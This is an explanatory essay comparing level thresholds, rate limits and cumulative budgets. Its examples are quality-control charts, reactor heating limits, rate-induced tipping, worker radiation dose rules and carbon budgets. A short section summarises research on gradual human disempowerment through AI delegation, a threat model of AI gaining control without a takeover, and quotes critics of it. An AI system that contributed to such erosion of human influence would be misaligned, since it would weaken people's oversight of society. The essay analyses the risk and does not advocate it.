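# Cumulative budgets and rate-of-change limits as alternatives to level thresholds

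## Limits on a level, a rate and a total

A safeguard usually measures a quantity, such as the pressure in a boiler, and acts when the reading gets too high. Most safeguards of this kind are level thresholds, which compare the quantity's present value with a set point and do nothing until the value reaches it, as a smoke alarm does. A rate limit instead caps how much a quantity may change, or how many events may occur, in a stated period. The daily maximum at a cash machine is a rate limit. A cumulative budget caps the total that may accumulate over a long or unlimited period. For example, a prepaid phone card runs out after a fixed number of minutes, whether its owner uses them in one day or over several months.

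The choice of limit matters most when change is slow. Drift is slow change in one direction where each step looks acceptable. Under a level threshold, it can continue for years with no response. The transfer of human work and decisions to AI systems may be drift, and it is unclear which type of limit, if any, would suit it.

### The three limits in symbols

Write $x(t)$ for the value of the quantity at time $t$.

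- A level threshold requires $x(t) < L$ at every moment, where $L$ is the set point.
- A rate limit requires $x(t) - x(t-w) \le r$. Here $w$ is the window, the period over which the change counts. (Where falls do harm as well as rises, the absolute value of the difference goes in.)
- A cumulative budget requires a running total to stay at or below $B$. The total may be accumulated exposure, $\int_0^t x(s)\,ds$, which keeps growing even while $x$ stands still. Or it may be the change from a baseline, $x(t) - x(0)$, where the baseline $x(0)$ is the recorded starting value. An allowance of this latter sort is an increment.

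A budget is itself a threshold, set on the accumulated total rather than the current level. An increment is even more like a level threshold. For a single site that starts at 20, "no more than 15 above baseline" is the same as a level threshold of 35. Across many sites, the two differ because each site's limit depends on its baseline, so a site that starts at 50 has a limit of 65. An increment caps the level only if the baseline stays fixed. Recording a new baseline every January turns the increment into a rate limit of 15 a year, with no ceiling on the level.

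A standard tool in factory quality control, the cumulative sum (cusum) chart, is built on this idea. The ordinary control chart, called a Shewhart chart, compares each new sample with an upper and a lower limit. On a cusum chart, each point uses all the samples so far, and the accumulated figure has its own decision limit (SAS manual, *XCHART Statement*). The cusum chart is better at finding small shifts, of about 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and Maghsoodloo (2013) says in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* that its main use is detecting gradual shifts or trends.

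Suppose the samples scatter normally around a target with a standard deviation of 1, and the process then shifts upward by 1. An alarm set at 3 above target now goes off for about one sample in 44. A cusum that adds up each sample's excess over the target, less 0.5 to absorb noise, gains 0.5 per sample on average and reaches a decision limit of 5 after roughly ten samples. The subtraction also mostly cancels any constant shift smaller than 0.5. The cusum can therefore still miss small shifts, but its range of undetected shifts is narrower than the level alarm's, and the designer can set that range by choosing how much to subtract.

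### A worked example

If $x$ starts at 20 and rises by 1 a month, a level alarm at 80 stays silent for 60 months. A limit of 6 units of increase in any twelve months trips just after month 6. A total allowance of 15 units above baseline runs out at month 15, when $x$ is 35, still 45 below the level alarm.

The table gives the month in which each limit trips for this path and three others, all starting from 20. The last column adds an exposure budget of 600 unit-months, where a unit-month is one unit of $x$ lasting one month.

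| Path of $x$ | Level of 80 | 6 in any 12 months | 15 above baseline | 600 unit-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 1 a month | 60 | just after 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Rises 0.5 a month | 120 | never | 30 | about 23 |
| Jumps to 34 in one day, then stays | never | first day | never | about 18 |
| Stays at 20 | never | never | never | 30 |

A rate limit does not stop the slow path. A rise of 0.5 a month is exactly the limit of 6 a year, so the path always complies, yet it reaches 80 in ten years. A rate limit alone sets the earliest date at which $x$ can reach a given level, but it does not cap the level. The delay may still help a good deal if people use the time to adapt or to find out where the danger lies.

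The jump from 20 to 34 in a day uses 14 of the 15 units allowed, so a rule that counts only the total increment treats it exactly like the same rise spread over a year. Only the rate limit is breached at once. The period over which the total is counted also matters. If the count restarts each calendar year, a rise of 6 on 31 December and another 6 on 1 January fall under separate allowances, even though $x$ has gone up by 12 in two days. A rolling window, which always looks back over the last twelve months, counts the two rises together.

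### Matching the limit to the harm

A limit on the total suits harm that accumulates. If every unit of $x$ does the same damage regardless of timing, and the damage never heals, then the harm is proportional to the exposure $\int x\,dt$. Regulators treat radiation doses in roughly this way. If damage heals within a year, a lifetime budget is stricter than necessary and a yearly budget is enough. If damage grows with the square of $x$, ten units for one day do ten times the harm of one unit for ten days, although the exposure is the same, so the budget also needs a limit on peaks.

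A level threshold suits a system that fails abruptly at a known level. A pressure vessel, for example, bursts at about the same pressure whether that pressure took an hour or a year to build up. If nobody knows the level at which failure occurs, the threshold is a guess.

A rate limit suits a system that can tolerate a new value but needs time to reach it. For example, when one face of a thick steel wall heats or cools before the other, the hot side goes into compression and the cold side into tension, and the cold side can crack. Engineering Library's *Thermal Shock* describes this effect in reactor vessels. The steel is sound at both temperatures, but the temperature difference between its faces during the change can damage it, and a faster change makes that difference larger.

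Machines often need limits on a level, a rate and a total. One US reactor's operating rules, on file at the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, combine a pressure limit of 200 pounds per square inch, a maximum heating and cooling rate of 100 °F an hour, and the number of thermal cycles the components were designed for. Another plant's rules, also on file at the NRC, give the number of cycles as 500 heat-ups and 500 cool-downs of the coolant system, each at less than 100 °F an hour. A full heat-up there runs from below 70 °F to above 541 °F, so it takes more than 4.7 hours.

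The hourly rate limit and the lifetime count of cycles are linked. According to training notes from Integrated Publishing's *Heatup Cooldown Rate Limits Summary*, engineers choose the rate so that the metal's fatigue life lasts at least as long as the plant's operating life. The rate limit therefore follows from the lifetime budget and restricts how much fatigue life each cycle uses. Exceeding the limit usually leads only to an assessment of how much future fatigue life the metal has lost.

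### Failure from speed alone

Rapid change does cumulative damage to steel, but it can make some other systems collapse outright, even when conditions never cross a critical level. This is called rate-induced tipping. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguished it from two better-known routes to sudden collapse. In one, conditions pass a critical level at which the system's stable state disappears or becomes unstable. In the other, random shocks knock the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state persists throughout but moves, and the system falls too far behind it.

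Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, use the analogy of a ball in a valley next to a hill. If the landscape slides sideways slowly, the ball stays in the valley. If it slides quickly, the ball ends up on the far side of the hilltop and rolls away, even though the valley and hill have kept their shape.

The simplest model of Ashwin and colleagues turns this picture into a recipe for a rate limit. In one dimension it reads

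$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,(x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the moving stable state and $k$ is the speed at which the system closes the gap. If $\tilde{x}$ moves at a steady speed $v$, the system ends up trailing it by $v/k$. Suppose the system can trail by at most a distance $R$ (the "tipping radius") before it escapes. Then it survives as long as $v < kR$. A system that closes a tenth of the gap each month, with a radius of 20, can follow a change of just under 2 a month.

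This is neat but somewhat risky, because $R$ is easy to overestimate. Ashwin and colleagues give a nonlinear example in which they can calculate the true critical rate. Using the full distance to the point of no return as the radius $R$ gives a permitted rate four times too high, because the pull back towards the stable state weakens as the system moves away from it. There can also be little warning. In a simple global climate model, they made the same change between the same two end states at slightly different speeds. The temperature recovered at a rate parameter of 0.18 a year but ran away at 0.19.

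van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found the same behaviour in a far larger climate model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current system that carries warm water north. They raised carbon dioxide to about four times its pre-industrial concentration at three speeds. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation was still stable at 5.5 °C of warming. At 2.5 and 5 parts per million a year, it began to collapse near 2 °C. The measured rise in carbon dioxide over the past decade is 2.6 parts per million a year. In the slow run, surface and deeper water in the North Atlantic grew lighter together, so the surface water could keep sinking. In the fast runs, the surface water grew lighter first and could no longer sink.

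That result comes from one model, which van Westen and colleagues had deliberately brought close to collapse by adding a large flow of fresh water to the Atlantic. They defend the addition as a correction, because the model is known to be too stable. But under an intermediate emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with the large flow and recovered with a smaller one, so the critical speed evidently depends on how close the system is to collapse at the start.

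A model small enough to solve on paper makes that dependence explicit. Hennessy, Popović and Sattar (2026), in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction*, describe a predator and its prey in a habitat that deteriorates at a constant rate. The prey need a minimum density, $a$ in the model's units, or they die out. The critical rate of decline is approximately

$$r_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{(1-a)(2-a)}{2}\,\delta,$$

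where $\delta$ is the initial margin between the state of the habitat and the value at which coexistence loses its stability. With $a = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this comes to about 0.019. Both species survive a decline at 0.01, and both go extinct at 0.03. Halve the margin and the permissible speed halves too.

A rate limit that is safe in one place may not be safe in another, and a single figure for $r$ is usually a simplification. Ritchie and colleagues add that the critical rate falls as the overall change gets bigger, and that reversing conditions too quickly can also tip a system that has come close to a critical level. (Reactor rules limit cooling as well as heating.) *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) describes networks in which slowing the change does not always help, and which avoid collapse only once the rate is practically zero. For a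 system like that, a rate limit would only postpone collapse, and the useful limit would be on the total.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models. Ritchie and colleagues' historical case is the near-blackout in England after the 1990 football World Cup semi-final (they call the tournament Euro 1990). Grid operators had prepared for high demand at the end of the match, but not for extra time and penalties, and when the surge came they had too little time to react. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor was "arguably" how fast demand rose rather than how high it peaked.

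### What such a limit needs

A level threshold is cheap to run. A gauge and a set point will do, and the gauge needs no memory. Limits on rates and totals ask for more, and most of the practical difficulty is in these six parts:

- A quantity. In the reactor it is the coolant's temperature for the rate limit, and a count of heat-ups and cool-downs for the budget.
- A meter, meaning the instrument, record or model that counts how much of the allowance has gone. A thermometer and a clock are enough for an hourly rate. A lifetime count needs a record that people keep honestly for decades.
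- A baseline. A new vessel starts at zero cycles, which is as clean as baselines get. Where change began long before anyone measured it, whoever picks the starting value also decides how much past change comes free.
- A window, which is an hour for the reactor's heating rate and the life of the plant for its cycles. The designer also has to decide on banking (carrying unused allowance into a later period) and borrowing (using a later period's allowance early). Either one permits a larger burst in a single period.
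- A holder of the allowance. The 500 cycles belong to one plant. When several firms or states draw on the same total, they need a rule for dividing it, or each has a reason to spend before the others do.
- A consequence, which can be anything from a written assessment to an automatic shutdown. Without one the limit is only a statistic.

### Drift and the case of AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a form of drift in which humans could lose influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a takeover or a sudden jump in what the systems can do. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and participants. Firms that hand tasks to cheaper and faster AI systems gain an advantage over firms that refuse. Each transfer makes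 sense to whoever makes it, but slightly weakens this dependence on people. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to care what its citizens want. This can happen even if every AI system does what its operators specified, so testing the systems one at a time would not reveal it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as disempowerment only if it is permanent, with no realistic means of getting it back, so temporary delegation does not qualify. It also points out that people could keep their formal authority after losing their effective influence, a loss that a meter counting human signatures would miss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded their authority. *Why do we need social singularity?*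 (2026) objects that such accounts of gradual loss of control assume uninterrupted technological progress.

If the scenario is even roughly right, a level threshold is hard to apply to it. Kulveit and colleagues survey possible remedies, but they list as an open research question where to find the "key thresholds or tipping points" beyond which human influence is critically compromised. They expect AI to spread faster than regulators can adapt, which is the kind of problem a rate limit addresses. They also expect the small losses of influence to accumulate and reinforce one another, which is closer to the case for limiting the total.

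## Radiation dose limits for workers

People who work with radiation in power stations, hospitals and laboratories usually receive it in small amounts over many years. Regulators worry most about cancers that may appear decades later. An alarm on the workplace radiation level would miss this harm, because the level may be no higher in a worker's thirtieth year than in the first. Regulators therefore give each worker a dose allowance, and employers record how much of it the worker has used.

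### The sievert and the worker's allowance

Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), which is one joule per kilogram. The same energy can do more or less harm depending on the type of radiation and the organ it reaches. Effective dose, measured in sieverts (Sv), adjusts for both:

$$E = \sum_T w_T \sum_R w_R\, D_{T,R}$$

Here $D_{T,R}$ is the absorbed dose to tissue $T$ from radiation of type $R$. The weight $w_R$ depends on the type of radiation, and $w_T$ reflects that tissue's share of the total harm from cancer and heritable disease. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) explains that the result is a single figure covering radiation from outside the body and from material a worker has inhaled or swallowed. For material inside the body, the whole dose an adult will receive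 over the next 50 years counts in the year of intake. Without this rule, a worker could receive a full new allowance each year while still being irradiated by plutonium taken in the year before.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent expert body that recommends limits to national regulators. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the ICRP's limit for workers as 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over a defined five-year period, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The limit excludes doses from natural background radiation and the worker's own medical scans, and the ICRP relaxes it for informed volunteers in an emergency.

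A worker can receive up to 100 mSv in five years, but no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The five-year limit is a cumulative budget, and the one-year limit restricts how quickly the worker can use it. If a regulator uses fixed, consecutive five-year periods instead of a rolling window, a worker could receive 50 mSv a year in the last two years of one period and the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years without breaching either limit.

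### Where the 100 mSv comes from

According to Kimyata Morgan Butler and Donald Cool in the Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit*, the ICRP judged that a dose of about 1 Sv over a working life was tolerable, meaning just short of unacceptable. Spread over 50 years of work, 1 Sv is 20 mSv a year.

Roger Clarke, a former chair of the ICRP, describes the judgement involved in setting the dose limit in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011). In 1977 the ICRP set the limit at 50 mSv a year. It noted that workers under that limit received about 5 mSv a year on average, and it put the risk of fatal cancer at 1% per sievert. On those figures, the average worker's risk was about 1 in 20,000 a year, comparable with the risk in other safe industries. This comparison used averages, so it did not show that the most heavily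 exposed workers were equally safe.

During the 1980s, more tumours appeared among the Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs. The new cases suggested that radiation raises a person's existing cancer risk by a percentage, rather than adding a fixed amount as the ICRP had assumed. Because cancer is much more common in old age, this raised the estimated harm, and by 1990 the ICRP's figure for workers was 4% per sievert.

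The ICRP then had to decide how much risk a worker could reasonably bear. It considered a 1 in 100 chance of death each year clearly unacceptable and took 1 in 1,000 as about the most that people ordinarily accept at work. Over 47 years of work, from 18 to 65, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to about 4.7%. A worker who receives 20 mSv in each of those years accumulates 940 mSv. At a fatal cancer risk of 4% per sievert, that dose carries a risk of nearly 4%. Adding an allowance for non-fatal cancers and hereditary harm brings the total to 5%, close to the 4.7% limit.

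The match is less close than it appears because the risk changes with age. It peaks in a person's late seventies, and even at 20 mSv a year it rises above 1 in 1,000 in their early sixties. The ICRP had to decide whether a death at 78 should count as much as one at 45.

The drafting group proposed a flat limit of 20 mSv a year. The main commission split six to six, in the only vote that Clarke knew of. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured the flat limit but declined to use his casting vote. The commission agreed to average the 20 mSv over five years and, for the members who wanted to keep 50 mSv, made that the maximum for any single year. The rate limit is thus largely the old yearly limit, kept for flexibility, while the risk calculation supports the five-year total.

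The United States kept its limit of 50 mSv a year, with no five-year average. The NRC declined to follow the ICRP in 1991, citing its regulatory experience, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to prepare a lower limit. A worker who received the full 50 mSv every year from age 18 to 65 would accumulate 2.35 Sv, two and a half times the total at the ICRP's average rate.

### Lifetime totals

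The ICRP used a lifetime dose to work out its limit, but it does not set a lifetime cap. The NRC similarly describes its own annual limits as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals" and explains that lifetime exposure is not practical to measure. Under such limits, a worker's unused allowance eventually lapses. A worker cannot use up a whole career's dose in ten years of radiation work, but can exceed 1 Sv in sixty.

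A regulator could instead let the allowance build up with age. At 5 rem a year (the rem is the American unit, equal to 10 mSv), a worker aged $N$ could have received a total of up to

$$5(N-18)\ \text{rem}.$$

This formula sets an exact limit on the lifetime total, but it lets workers carry forward a large unused allowance. A person who begins radiation work at 40 starts with an allowance of 110 rem (1.1 Sv). A second limit of 3 rem in any quarter would prevent the worker from receiving it all at once, but would still permit 12 rem a year. The worker could continue at that rate for more than 15 years before reaching the lifetime limit. The formula would therefore restrict young workers much more than those who started late.

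American rules already contain one lifetime budget. Since 1991, employers have been able to plan a "special exposure" that takes a worker above the annual limit, up to twice that limit in a year. Over the worker's lifetime, such exposures may total no more than five times the annual limit, or 25 rem for the whole body. Before each one, the employer must establish the worker's lifetime dose history. The NRC says no employer has ever reported using the procedure, which it attributes to the paperwork and the rule's emphasis on exceptional circumstances.

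In July 2026 the NRC proposed a lighter procedure with a rolling window. The employer would subtract the worker's dose over the current year and the previous four from 25 rem, the allowance for five years. The worker could receive the remainder this year, as long as the year's total dose did not exceed twice the annual limit. For example, a worker who received 4 rem in each of the last four years would have 9 rem available this year. The employer would have to approve the extra dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker the estimated dose and its risks. Minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy could not take part.

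The table applies these limits to four patterns of dose. It assumes that the worker had no dose before the five years began.

| Dose in each of five years (mSv) | Total | ICRP limit | Ordinary US limit | US limit with the proposed extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 | total too high | allowed | allowed |
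| 0, 0, 0, 0, 90 | 90 | one year too high | one year too high | allowed |

The last pattern has the smallest total dose, but both existing limits forbid it. Forbidding it makes sense if 90 mSv in one year does more harm than 90 mSv spread over five years.

### Why regulators add doses together

The case for adding doses rests on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose, down to zero. If a dose $d$ adds a risk of $kd$, then two doses $d_1$ and $d_2$ add $k(d_1+d_2)$, however far apart they are. If there were a safe threshold for each day's dose, a worker could stay below it for a whole career with no added risk, and the lifetime total would not measure the worker's risk.

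According to Harrison and colleagues, the use of effective dose assumes the linear model, that slow and sudden exposures do equal harm at low doses, and that dose from inside the body counts the same as dose from outside. One consequence is that the limit does not mark a boundary between safe and dangerous, as Japan's Ministry of the Environment points out in *Principles of Radiological Protection* (2013). A worker who receives 21 mSv a year is at very slightly more risk than one who receives 19.

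Other kinds of radiation damage do have thresholds. Skin burns, for example, appear only above a certain dose and get worse as the dose rises. Spreading the dose out reduces this damage, because the body repairs some of it between exposures. The ICRP has separate yearly dose limits to prevent such harm, including 500 mSv for the skin.

The NRC has extended the linear reasoning about cancer in a 2026 proposal to delete an hourly limit of 0.02 mSv in areas open to the public. The agency argues that the yearly public limit of 1 mSv is enough, because a person could receive that whole dose in an instant with minimal effect on safety.

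The evidence for the linear model is strongest at high doses. Much of it comes from the atomic bomb survivors, many of whom received a large dose at once. Below about 100 mGy the effect is hard to detect, because about 20% of Americans die of a solid cancer (any cancer other than those of the blood) anyway. Some scientists therefore divide the risk for slow or small doses by a "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor". A factor of 2 would mean a sievert received slowly does half the harm of one received at once. The NRC cites DNA repair and cells' adaptive responses as reasons to doubt the linear model, but it calls the choice of factor a matter of scientific judgement.

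### The study of nuclear workers

Nuclear workers provide a more direct test because they receive their doses slowly and employers have measured those doses for decades. The largest recent study of them is the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS). *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) covers 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, who were followed for an average of nearly 35 years. By the end of follow-up, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers.

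The researchers added up each worker's badge readings, corrected them for known errors in older badges, and converted the result to a dose to the colon. They then compared death rates among workers of the same country, sex, age, period of birth, social position and length of employment. Because cancers take time to develop, they ignored the most recent ten years of dose. Their model was

$$I = I_0\,(1 + \beta Z),$$

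where $I_0$ is the death rate without occupational dose, $Z$ is the accumulated dose and $\beta$ is the proportional increase per gray. They estimated $\beta$ for solid cancers at 0.52, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77. An accumulated dose of 100 mGy would thus raise a worker's death rate from solid cancer by about 5%. The average dose to the colon among exposed workers was 20.9 mGy, which corresponds to an increase of about 1%.

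A straight line fitted the data reasonably well. Among workers with less than 100 mGy, the slope was about twice as steep, at 1.12 per gray, so there was no sign that harm per gray was smaller at low doses. Below 20 mGy the estimate was 1.30, but the interval, from −1.33 to 4.06, was too wide to show whether harm rose with dose.

Smoking could have distorted the results, because the study had no record of who smoked. Richardson and colleagues left out lung cancer and still found an increase of 0.46 per gray. They also found little link between dose and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking causes but low doses of radiation are not known to cause. Smoking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the check is indirect.

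The difference between generations of workers is harder to explain. The estimate was 0.20 per gray for people hired before 1958, with an interval that included zero, and 1.22 per gray for those hired later. Early badges were less accurate, which may account for some of the gap. Richardson and colleagues caution against comparing such subgroups too closely because they also differ in other ways, such as time since exposure.

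The study found no reduction in harm from slow doses. The comparable estimate for men exposed to the atomic bombs at ages 20 to 60 is 0.32 per sievert. A more recent analysis of the survivors, which the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission lists in *INWORKS*, gives 0.44 per gray. If slow doses did half as much harm, the nuclear workers' figure would be about 0.16 to 0.22, which is below the INWORKS interval. But the survivors' figures also have wide margins of error, so a modest reduction remains possible.

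Other worker studies are less conclusive. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, found an increase of 0.28 per sievert among 167,003 British workers, many of whom are also in INWORKS. Workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, received much higher doses, and the estimate for them is between a quarter and a third of the INWORKS figure. An earlier study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries reported an increase of 0.97 per sievert, but the result was no longer significant once the researchers excluded Canada, where the dose measurements were uncertain (*Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*).

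Limiting cumulative dose is sensible if doses received slowly cause roughly the harm that the linear model predicts, and INWORKS supports that down to several tens of milligrays. It gives little support for a separate limit on dose rate to prevent cancer at these levels.

### The American dispute over doses below the limit

If every dose carries some risk, keeping below the limit is not enough, so regulators have also required employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In practice this duty seems to matter more than the limit. The average worker's career dose in INWORKS was 17.7 mGy, less than the ICRP's average limit would allow in a single year. The NRC reports that American workers rarely approach even small fractions of their limits, and it credits employers' efforts to reduce doses, which are generally based on ALARA.

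On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed limits below which nobody would need to reduce doses further. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the Energy Department has since removed ALARA from its own regulations. The NRC published its proposal on 1 July 2026. In late August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described the change as in preparation. Speakers at a meeting that AIP covered expected the final rules in November.

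The NRC decided to keep the linear model, so the dose limits for workers remain unchanged. It found no alternative with enough scientific support, and it cited a 2020 analysis concluding that a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem. That is a fifth of what American workers may receive in one year, so a dose at the current annual limit could not be considered harmless.

The ALARA requirement would end, however. In 2021 the NRC defended it against petitioners who claimed that small doses are beneficial, explaining that employers only needed to take reasonable measures. The NRC now says that employers and inspectors have stopped asking what is reasonable and often treat any available dose reduction as compulsory. Its own benchmark for avoiding one person-rem (one rem to one person) is $5,200 in 2014 prices, and it says that companies' internal figures are generally well above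 this. By that benchmark, a $100,000 shield would be worth installing if it saved twenty workers 1 rem each, but not if it saved only ten workers that amount.

The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which employers' duties begin at set doses. Employers would train workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year, monitor those expected to receive more than 5 mSv, and use a special procedure for anyone who is to exceed 50 mSv. Under the guidance, employers could use the $5,200 test as one way to decide on further protection. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save industry about $9.5 million a year.

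Supporters mainly see this as making the rules clearer. In KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the commission is removing ambiguity and leaving exposure standards unchanged. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, calls ALARA a "moving target" for regulation. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, expects companies to keep reducing doses. They have a financial reason, since areas with more radiation need more surveys and tighter access control.

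The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes the proposal in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, noting that the NRC itself has confirmed the basis of the linear model, under which no dose is entirely safe. Edwin Lyman, who directs the group's work on nuclear power safety, warns that some permitted doses could rise while staying under the cap. He singles out the standard for radioactive emissions, which the NRC would raise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year for a member of the public. The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at the higher level would add about 0.09 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, compared with about 0.04 at the current one.

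The linear model can support either side of the argument. It implies that avoiding a millisievert is worth the same at any dose, which is a reason to keep reducing small doses but also to stop when further reductions become too expensive. In practice, doses might drift upward under the proposal. A workforce whose average rose from 2 to 15 mSv a year would remain within both the American and the ICRP limits. ALARA would require the employer to justify that rise, whereas under the proposal, preventing it would depend largely on how strictly inspectors applied the guidance and whether employers still had financial reasons to keep doses low.

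### Badges, registers and two ways round them

A dose budget requires measuring each worker's dose, so workers wear a personal dosimeter, usually a badge, which an employer or a laboratory reads at intervals. The first badges, in the 1940s, held photographic film behind small metal filters. From the 1970s employers largely replaced them with thermoluminescent dosimeters, which contain a material that stores energy from radiation and gives it off as light when heated. Before about 1965 workers commonly exchanged their badges every week or two, and later every month or quarter. A badge cannot measure radioactive material inside the body, so employers also test samples from workers who may have inhaled or swallowed some.

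The readings are useful only if someone adds them up across years and employers. France records workers' doses in a national register, SISERI, and *Cohort profile* (Lopes, Baudin and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of medical workers drawn from it. Britain has the National Registry for Radiation Workers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists approved dosimetry services and radiation passbooks among the requirements that regulators added to the ICRP's advice. When a worker reaches a limit, the employer has to keep that person away from further exposure until the next period begins.

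The cumulative total can also omit low doses. American employers need to monitor only workers who are likely to receive more than 5 mSv in a year, a tenth of the limit. Someone who received 4 mSv every year from 18 to 65 would accumulate 188 mSv, possibly with none of it recorded. That is much less than 1 Sv, but about nine times the average dose to the colon in INWORKS.

Employers can also comply by spreading the dose over more workers, which the NRC reports some companies do when a maintenance job would take workers over the limit. Suppose a repair involves 200 mSv. Four workers could take 50 mSv each, or ten could take 20 mSv each. The ten would all be within the ICRP's average, but the collective dose, the sum over all workers, would still be 200 mSv. At a risk of 4% per sievert, the expected number of deaths is 0.008 in both cases. The collective dose may even rise with more workers,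 because each one picks up some dose on the way in and out.

Temporary workers make it easier to spread the dose, since an employer can hire them for one job and has no need to save their dose allowance for the next. Spreading can be legitimate, because it protects each person from a high individual risk. Harrison and colleagues recommend considering collective dose alongside the distribution of individual doses when choosing between a few large exposures and many small ones. A price per person-rem accounts for the collective dose that individual limits leave out, making a shield worth paying for even when no worker is near the limit. The NRC's proposed extension would have the opposite effect from spreading, letting fewer workers take larger doses.

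The other way to get around the limit is to falsify the dose reading. A badge measures only the radiation that reaches it, so a worker who covers it with lead or leaves it in a locker will have a low reading but receive the same dose. The temptation is greatest near the limit, when a few more millisieverts could put the worker out of a job or leave the employer without a skilled welder. Supervisors can compare the badges of people who did the same work, but this won't reveal the tampering if the whole crew has covered theirs.

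## Carbon budgets and the dropped limit on the rate of warming

Carbon dioxide emissions, like radiation doses, have a cumulative effect. The warming they cause depends on the total emitted, and hardly at all on the year in which each tonne was emitted. Scientists can therefore state a cumulative budget, the amount of CO2 that the world can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. In the 1990s some researchers also proposed a limit on the rate of warming. Governments adopted a limit on the level of warming and scientists later worked out the budget, but the rate limit dropped out of the discussion. The planet is now warming faster than the researchers who proposed the rate limit thought acceptable.

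### Why the total matters

Each extra tonne of CO2 traps a little less heat than the one before, because the CO2 already in the air absorbs much of the radiation that the gas can absorb. On its own, this would make warming level off as emissions mounted. But as the total grows, the oceans and forests take up a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air, and the two effects roughly cancel.

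The timing of emissions hardly matters, for a related reason. If emissions stopped tomorrow, the ocean would keep absorbing CO2, which would cool the planet. But the deep ocean would take up less and less heat, which would warm the surface. These effects also roughly offset each other, so the temperature would stay about the same.

The result is close to a straight line,

$$\Delta T \approx \kappa E,$$

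where $E$ is the total CO2 emitted and $\kappa$ is the warming per unit. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, use a median value for $\kappa$ of 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes (a gigatonne, Gt, is a billion tonnes). The world emits about 42 Gt a year, so CO2 alone adds about 0.019 °C a year.

Warming rises roughly in a straight line with cumulative CO2 emissions, so a level threshold for temperature can be converted into a budget for emissions. The budget is easier to administer than the temperature limit because officials can count the tonnes of CO2 each country emits each year.

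### The 2026 budget for 1.5 °C

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly 200 countries agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues update the budget every year, using the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. For 1.5 °C they start from

$$\frac{1.5-1.24-0.10}{0.45}\times 1000 \approx 360\ \text{Gt}.$$

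The 1.24 °C is the warming that people have caused since 1850–1900, averaged over the years 2016 to 2025. The 0.10 °C is the further warming they expect from emissions other than CO2, such as methane. Because the ten-year average describes the middle of the decade, they then subtract the 213 Gt that the world emitted in the second half of it. They take off another 7 Gt for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. That leaves about 130 Gt from the start of 2026, or a little over three years of emissions. (The rounded inputs shown here give 136.)

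This budget gives an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. A better chance requires a smaller budget, as the table shows.

| Warming limit | Budget for a 10% chance (Gt) | 50% chance | 83% chance | Years left at 42 Gt a year, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 480 | 130 | 30 | 3 |
| 1.7 °C | 1,210 | 500 | 300 | 12 |
| 2.0 °C | 2,300 | 1,050 | 690 | 25 |

At 42 Gt a year, the 30 Gt for an 83% chance would have lasted until about September 2026.

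This table understates the uncertainty, because its percentages cover only the uncertainty in $\kappa$. Other emissions could fall by more or less than expected, which would move each budget by around 200 Gt either way. The central figures assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four fifths. If methane and nitrous oxide fall by less, the CO2 budget shrinks. Sulphur dioxide has the opposite effect because it forms particles that reflect sunlight, so cutting it adds to warming.

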